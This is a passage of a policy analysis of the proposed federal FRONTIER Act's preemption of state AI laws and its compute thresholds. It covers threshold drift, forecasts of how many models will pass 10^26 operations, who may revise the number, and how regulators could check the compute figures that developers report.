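The federal bill would change who counts as a large developer. SB 53, as enacted, puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years would be large in California but not under the federal bill. Only the federal bill would count a company as large if it had $60 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI over the same period.

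It is unclear whether the ban covers existing state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" such requirements, which suggests that it does, but the word "new" suggests that it might not. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets in its summary, but the bill's text, which a court would consider first, does not name them.

The ban also refers to AI models in general, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. A state that wanted to regulate models above 10^25 operations could argue that those below 10^26 cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" as the bill defines it, so the state can still regulate them. Developers would reply that Congress wanted one national standard. If the state won, the federal threshold would also determine which models states could regulate, and they could regulate more models if the Under Secretary raised it.

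The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to ArcaMax. The July bill's ban covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption", according to Capitol Releases.

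The ban would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have six months to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. If the ban covers existing laws, California's requirements would lapse before the federal ones replaced them. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the ban on each subject until the matching federal duty begins.

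## Keeping thresholds current and checking reports

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act this month, it would write into law a threshold that the White House chose in October 2023. Developers have since trained much larger models and found ways to get the same results from fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more of the ordinary developers as their budgets grow, and misses more of the capable models as training methods improve.

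### How fast the threshold drifts

Training compute for frontier language models was still growing fivefold a year in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The other rate that matters is algorithmic efficiency, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers disagree about it by more than a factor of ten:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from 231 language models of 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall of about 2.7 times a year.
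- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16 or 60, depending on how it combines results from different levels of capability.

The lowest estimate covers only pre-training and uses data from before reasoning models appeared, while Epoch AI's guess includes later stages of training. All three are based on limited data, because developers often don't publish their compute and models soon reach top scores on the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them. Epoch AI notes that fitting a line to a handful of models has sometimes produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000 times a year.

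Suppose a mid-sized developer's largest training run uses 2 × 10^25 operations, and its training compute grows as fast as that of frontier developers. Suppose also that a model currently needs 5 × 10^26 operations to learn some dangerous hacking ability.

| Time from now | Developer's largest run | Compute needed for the ability, if it falls 2.7 times a year | Compute needed, if it falls 10 times a year |
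|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| One year | 1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 5 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |

After two years the developer is well above 10^26, although it has only kept pace with the industry. By then, anyone can also train a model with the hacking ability and stay below the threshold. This becomes possible after about 20 months at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster rate.

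Chips are also getting cheaper, with performance per dollar rising 49 per cent a year. Even at the slower rate of efficiency gains, the cost of reaching the ability therefore falls about fourfold a year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, it would drop from $350 million to about $22 million in two years.

Small models may become dangerous more slowly than this example suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, a new model design and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so a developer with little compute would benefit less. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the paper extends the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Small developers can also use distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept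 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

Growth in training compute could also slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training compute. The leading developers can outpace chip production for now by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI warns that they may not be able to keep doing so beyond the next few years.

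### How many models will pass 10^26

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148. Epoch AI made a separate forecast in May 2025.

| Epoch AI's scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off and few developers stay near the frontier | 10 | 61 |
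| Median: past trends continue | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and many developers compete | 80 | 528 |

The number of reports Commerce would receive could differ from these forecasts, which include foreign models that American law might not reach and leave out models that developers never announce. One company may also train several models. Still, BIS planned its 2024 rule for at most 15 companies, and an office sized for that many could struggle with the number of models in the median forecast for 2030.

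A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the workload steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. But that run's size is hard to know. The largest publicly known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If the largest run, including any undisclosed runs, has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it is now about 5 × 10^27, and the threshold should be 5 × 10^26.

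From mandatory reports, the government would learn the true record for training compute, and it could publish a new threshold each year. However, raising the threshold would not bring in the efficient models that already fall below it, and would exclude more of them.

### Who may change the number

| Instrument | Who acts | Direction | How often | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting four other officials | Up or down | "As needed on a regular basis" | Not stated; BIS's draft rule would have required notice and comment |
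| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years | Notice and comment, then at least 180 days before the change takes effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | Up or down | "When necessary" | Delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Up or down | Yearly recommendations | An ordinary bill |

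The 2023 order gave the Secretary the most freedom but set no date for using it. The Secretary never finished the first version of the technical conditions, so there was nothing to update.

Europe's experience also shows that an easy procedure may not be enough. The AI Act, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and the Commission can start doing so without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

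The European Commission made a review of the AI Act threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April it still had not committed to an update, though tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

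California has a firm schedule for reviewing its definitions but weaker power to change them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final law only lets the Department of Technology make recommendations, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

Under California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. If the FRONTIER Act left existing state laws in place, an increase in the federal threshold could therefore lead California to raise its own.

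### The case for and against increases only

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary may raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but may not lower them, and would have to write a regulation to raise them. The AI Diffusion Rule's adjustment for open models could also only raise its threshold, but it worked automatically.

This limit protects small developers. A startup planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations could raise money knowing that no official could extend the bill's duties to it. That certainty is valuable because the basic duties apply to developers regardless of revenue, and a violation can cost up to $1 million a day. Without the limit, the bill would also give considerable power to an official not confirmed by the Senate, who could then regulate hundreds more companies.

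However, the bill has a gentler way to prevent sudden coverage. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation, and only for duties that arise after that. This delay does little for companies when the threshold rises, because they would want the relief at once. It would help them much more if the threshold fell, but the bill doesn't allow Commerce to lower it.

The bill's criteria fit poorly with the limit. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, and to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" in doing so. Such advances often mean that a dangerous ability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who reached that conclusion could only leave the threshold unchanged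 and ask Congress to act.

Until Congress acted, the government would have little power under the bill over a dangerous model below 10^26. Its developer would not have to report incidents, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, unless the model was a fine-tuned or distilled version of one already under an order.

Other developers can catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. A review every two years is slow by comparison, though GLM-5.3 may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

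The limit would also make mistakes harder to correct. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and testers then found a dangerous model at 3 × 10^26, it is doubtful that the Under Secretary could lower it again. Repealing the increase would restore the original threshold, but a developer could argue that this was a forbidden reduction. A cautious official might therefore avoid raising the threshold, which would hurt the small developers the limit is supposed to protect.

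Even threshold increases could come late. If the Under Secretary waited two years for the first review, spent seven months on the regulation and then waited 180 days, frontier training compute would by then have grown about 140-fold at the current rate.

The limit is reasonable for the general threshold but too strict without an exception. Congress could keep it and let the Under Secretary designate individual models below 10^26, based on published test results that the developer could challenge. This would cover a dangerous small model without imposing duties on every developer of models that size. The European Commission already has a similar power. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

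### What an agency could compare a report with

Regulators still rely on the compute figures developers report. An agency could compare those figures with several kinds of outside evidence, but none of it measures training compute directly.

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. In tests with cooperative cloud companies, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The records also don't cover chips that a developer owns, and no single cloud company can see what a customer does elsewhere.

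**Chip sales.** Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The number of chips a company owns sets an upper limit on what it could have trained, but regulators can't tell from ownership alone whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which software found every data centre above that size in satellite images but missed all of the smaller ones in its sample. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, slightly longer than Epoch AI's practical limit for a training run. So almost any single site that can train a reportable model should be visible in satellite images, unless its owner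 hides it.

This would change if the threshold were much lower. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in the same 290 days, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Regulators who want to cover efficient models would therefore have to accept weaker checks.

The yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework, but auditors would not necessarily have to recalculate the training compute. A company that falsely claimed that it trained its largest model with fewer than 10^26 operations might never have to hire an auditor.

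On 2 August 2026, the European Union gained the power to demand access to models, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Testing a model can reveal what it can do but gives only a rough idea of its training compute.

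**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal things that outsiders cannot detect, such as an instruction to exclude part of a training run from the total. SB 53 requires employers to tell staff about their rights and maintain anonymous reporting channels. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection.

### What chips could record about themselves

The most direct check would be a meter inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for finding faults. Ansari warns that the chip's owner could tamper with them through its software. The counters could therefore help audit only a cooperative company.

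Researchers have proposed sturdier designs. One would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1 per cent of its area. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. If chipmakers started now, regulators could start relying on it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

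Ansari also considers cryptographic proof of training, in which a developer would prove mathematically how it trained a model without revealing its secrets. This method, too, is among the least mature. For the next several years, an agency would have to combine ordinary business records with interviews and inspections.

### Which false reports would go unnoticed

An agency would find it hardest to catch a developer that was slightly over the threshold. Suppose billing records show that a customer used 30,000 H100s for 100 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The total would be 9 × 10^25 at 35 per cent utilisation, which is below the reporting threshold, and 1.2 × 10^26 at 45 per cent, which is above it. The agency would need the developer's own logs to determine the actual utilisation.

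| False or missing report | What might reveal it | Would the agency probably notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A company hides a run of 10^27 operations | Chip purchases, power use, satellite images, an unusually capable model | Yes, at least that something was missing |
| A company reports 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25 | Training logs | No |
| A company divides a run among several cloud companies | Combined billing records | Only if someone combines them |
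| A company trains on its own chips but says they were serving users | Network and power patterns, employees | Probably not |
| A company leaves out reinforcement learning or the writing of synthetic data | Training logs, employees | No |
| A company spreads a run over many small sites | Chip sales, employees | Probably not |

A model that becomes dangerous through heavy use of inference compute would not appear in the table, because its developer could accurately report training compute that is below the threshold.

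The agency could make small lies harder by asking companies for more than the total number of operations. If companies also reported the number and type of chips, the dates, the number format and the utilisation, officials could compare most of these details with billing and purchase records. The agency could also require developers to keep training logs for any run above half the threshold. Inspectors could then check the logs when a company reported a figure just below 10^26 operations.

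### A checklist for a well-maintained threshold

- **Purpose.** Does the law state whether the threshold is meant to cover the largest models or the most dangerous ones?
- **Direction.** Can someone lower the threshold, or at least designate a dangerous model below it?
- **Timing.** Is there a review every year, with a date for the decision? Frontier training compute grows about 25-fold in two years at the current rate.
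- **Reasons.** Does the agency publish how many models and developers the threshold covers, including when it decides to change nothing?
- **Notice.** Do developers get enough warning of a lower threshold to finish a training run they have already planned?
- **Counting.** Do all developers use the same published method, and can they apply it before training?
- **Checking.** Has anyone outside the company compared its reports with chip, billing or power records, and what errors did they find?
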